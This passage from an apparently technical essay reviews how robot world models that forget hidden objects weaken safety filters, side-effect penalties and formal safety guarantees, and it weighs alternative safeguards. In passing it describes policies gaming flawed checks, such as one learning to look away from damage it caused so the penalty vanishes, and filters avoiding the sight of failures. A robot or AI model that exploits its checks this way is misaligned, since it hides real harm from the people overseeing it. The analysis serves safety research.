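Suppose a robot watched someone put a glass behind a cereal box, and the policy now proposes pushing the box back. If the latent state still includes the glass, the safety filter can predict that the glass will fall. If it doesn't, the filter evaluates the push as if the space behind the box were empty and accepts it. A recurrent latent state could carry the glass forward, but only if training rewarded keeping it.

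The safety labels may not give the model a reason to keep track of hidden objects. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), for example, the labels mark visible hazards, so a hidden glass wouldn't count as a hazard until it had started to fall.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a hazard of this kind in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. A robot had to keep a pot of wax from overheating, but an ordinary colour camera doesn't show temperature. Filters that learned from the camera alone could avoid the sight of a failure instead of preventing it. To address this, they trained the model with an additional sensor so that its latent state would also represent temperature. The robot didn't need that sensor after training.

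Missing information can also make a filter too cautious. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter gives the same answer for both, so it either accepts a dangerous action or refuses a safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this by grouping similar states and actions and checking which groups contain both safe and unsafe outcomes. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety had the fewest mixed groups, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A separate encoder doesn't have to drop safety information to make room for everything else the planner needs. But it can't recover a hidden object unless its input includes some record of the past.

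### Side effects that fade from the prediction

Some proposals for safe agents penalize lasting changes that the task doesn't require. An agent sent to fetch a book shouldn't break a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state after the agent's actions with the state that would have followed if it had done nothing:

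$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left\{R(s^{\text{nothing}}, s) - R(s^{\text{agent}}, s),\; 0\right\}$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states and $R(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is high. Opening a door costs almost nothing, because the agent can close it again.

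What follows is an inference from the tests of world models, not an experimental result. If an agent uses a forgetful model to calculate such a penalty, the model may predict that the damage disappears. Suppose breaking the vase adds 10 to a plan's cost if the vase is still broken at the end of the rollout, and walking round it adds 2. Once the robot has left the room, the model loses the damage with probability 0.05 in each frame. After $k$ frames, the expected penalty is

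$$10 \times 0.95^k$$

which falls below 2 after 32 frames, or about a second of video. From then on, the plan that breaks the vase has the lower cost. A longer rollout, which ought to give a better picture of lasting effects, makes the penalty smaller.

A model that restores objects to their old state when they come back into view would cause a worse error. In such a model, the robot can repair a broken vase by leaving the room and coming back. The state with an intact vase stays easy to reach, so the penalty is close to zero even for damage that nobody can undo in reality. A policy trained in this model could learn to turn away from anything it had broken, much as the filters in the wax experiment learned to avoid seeing a failure.

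Measuring the largest change at any point in the rollout would help, because the model usually predicts the vase breaking before the damage disappears from later predictions. A safety filter's value already does this by keeping the worst margin along the path. But measuring change this way would also penalize the agent for every door it opened and closed again, which the original measure was designed to avoid.

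Forgetting can also make a safety check report false side effects. If the vase disappears from the rollout in which the agent acts but not from the one in which it does nothing, the check attributes the loss to the agent, even if the agent never touched the vase. Using the same random noise in both rollouts, as Chowdhury and colleagues did when comparing plans, should make this error rarer.

### Guarantees that depend on the model

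*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety on proof as well as testing. The proposal has three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Such a proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the model no longer represents the box in the doorway, a verifier can correctly prove that the robot won't hit anything in the model, and the real robot can still hit the box. The safe-horizon theorem has a similar weakness, because one object that the model always deletes can reduce the theorem's guarantee to two steps.

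Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and respond by requiring a better kind of model. They rank a learned simulator that nobody can inspect just above having no explicit world model. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. They also want a model to represent uncertainty about how the world works, so that the proof covers more than one possibility.

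An explicit model is a promising answer for object persistence because whoever writes it can include the rule that an object stays where it is until something moves it. A verifier can then rely on that rule for as many steps as it needs. The starting state could still be wrong, since the rule keeps the box in the doorway only if the robot noticed the box and recorded it correctly. An audited model is also much harder to write for a family kitchen than for a warehouse with marked shelves, and video models are attractive mainly because they remove the need to write one.

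### Weighing the safeguards

Uncertainty estimates are easy to add but poorly suited to detecting forgotten objects. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* addresses a robot whose model can imagine driving into a dangerous region it has no data from. The filter treats highly uncertain predictions as possible hazards, which makes sense for unfamiliar places. But a closed cupboard is familiar, and a model that has forgotten the pan inside can predict an empty shelf with complete confidence. As with *RENEW*, comparing several copies of the model doesn't help if they all forget the same object.

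Using several prediction heads can also fail in other ways. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that its simulator, when rebuilt with five heads, went from predicting almost no falls to predicting one in every episode. One policy trained in the rebuilt simulator stood in place, and another still fell every time.

An explicit record of the scene addresses the problem more directly. If the robot records that the hob is on, a simple program can stop the robot from leaving the kitchen, without generating any video. The record can be wrong or out of date, such as a map that shows a moved bin in its old place. But people can read and correct it, which they can't do with 544 unlabelled numbers.

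Of these safeguards, only real-world trials can reveal errors nobody anticipated. They are most useful when developers choose them from the rollouts that the model passed as safe, because any missed dangers are among those. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also recommends testing a simulator under heavy optimization to see whether a policy can exploit its visual artefacts or false contacts.

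The number of trials limits what these checks can establish, though. If a policy has no failures in $n$ independent trials, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The Veo evaluation used 1,600 trials, or about 200 for each of the eight policies. A policy with no failures in 200 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

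Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm when all other safeguards have failed. A robot could be required to look at the real scene, or ask someone, before it pours, cuts, heats or throws anything away. If people list these actions in advance, the rule doesn't depend on the world model. The rule slows the robot somewhat, and the list will be incomplete because whether an action is reversible can depend on something hidden. For example, pushing a cereal box is harmless unless there is a glass behind it.

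For a household robot, the most sensible approach is probably to keep an explicit list of known hazards and have the robot look again before it takes any action on the list. Real trials can then show which hazards are missing. A learned simulator can still help by generating dangerous situations to test, since a false alarm there does little harm. Its prediction that a plan is safe should count for much less, especially when the plan depends on something the robot can no longer see.
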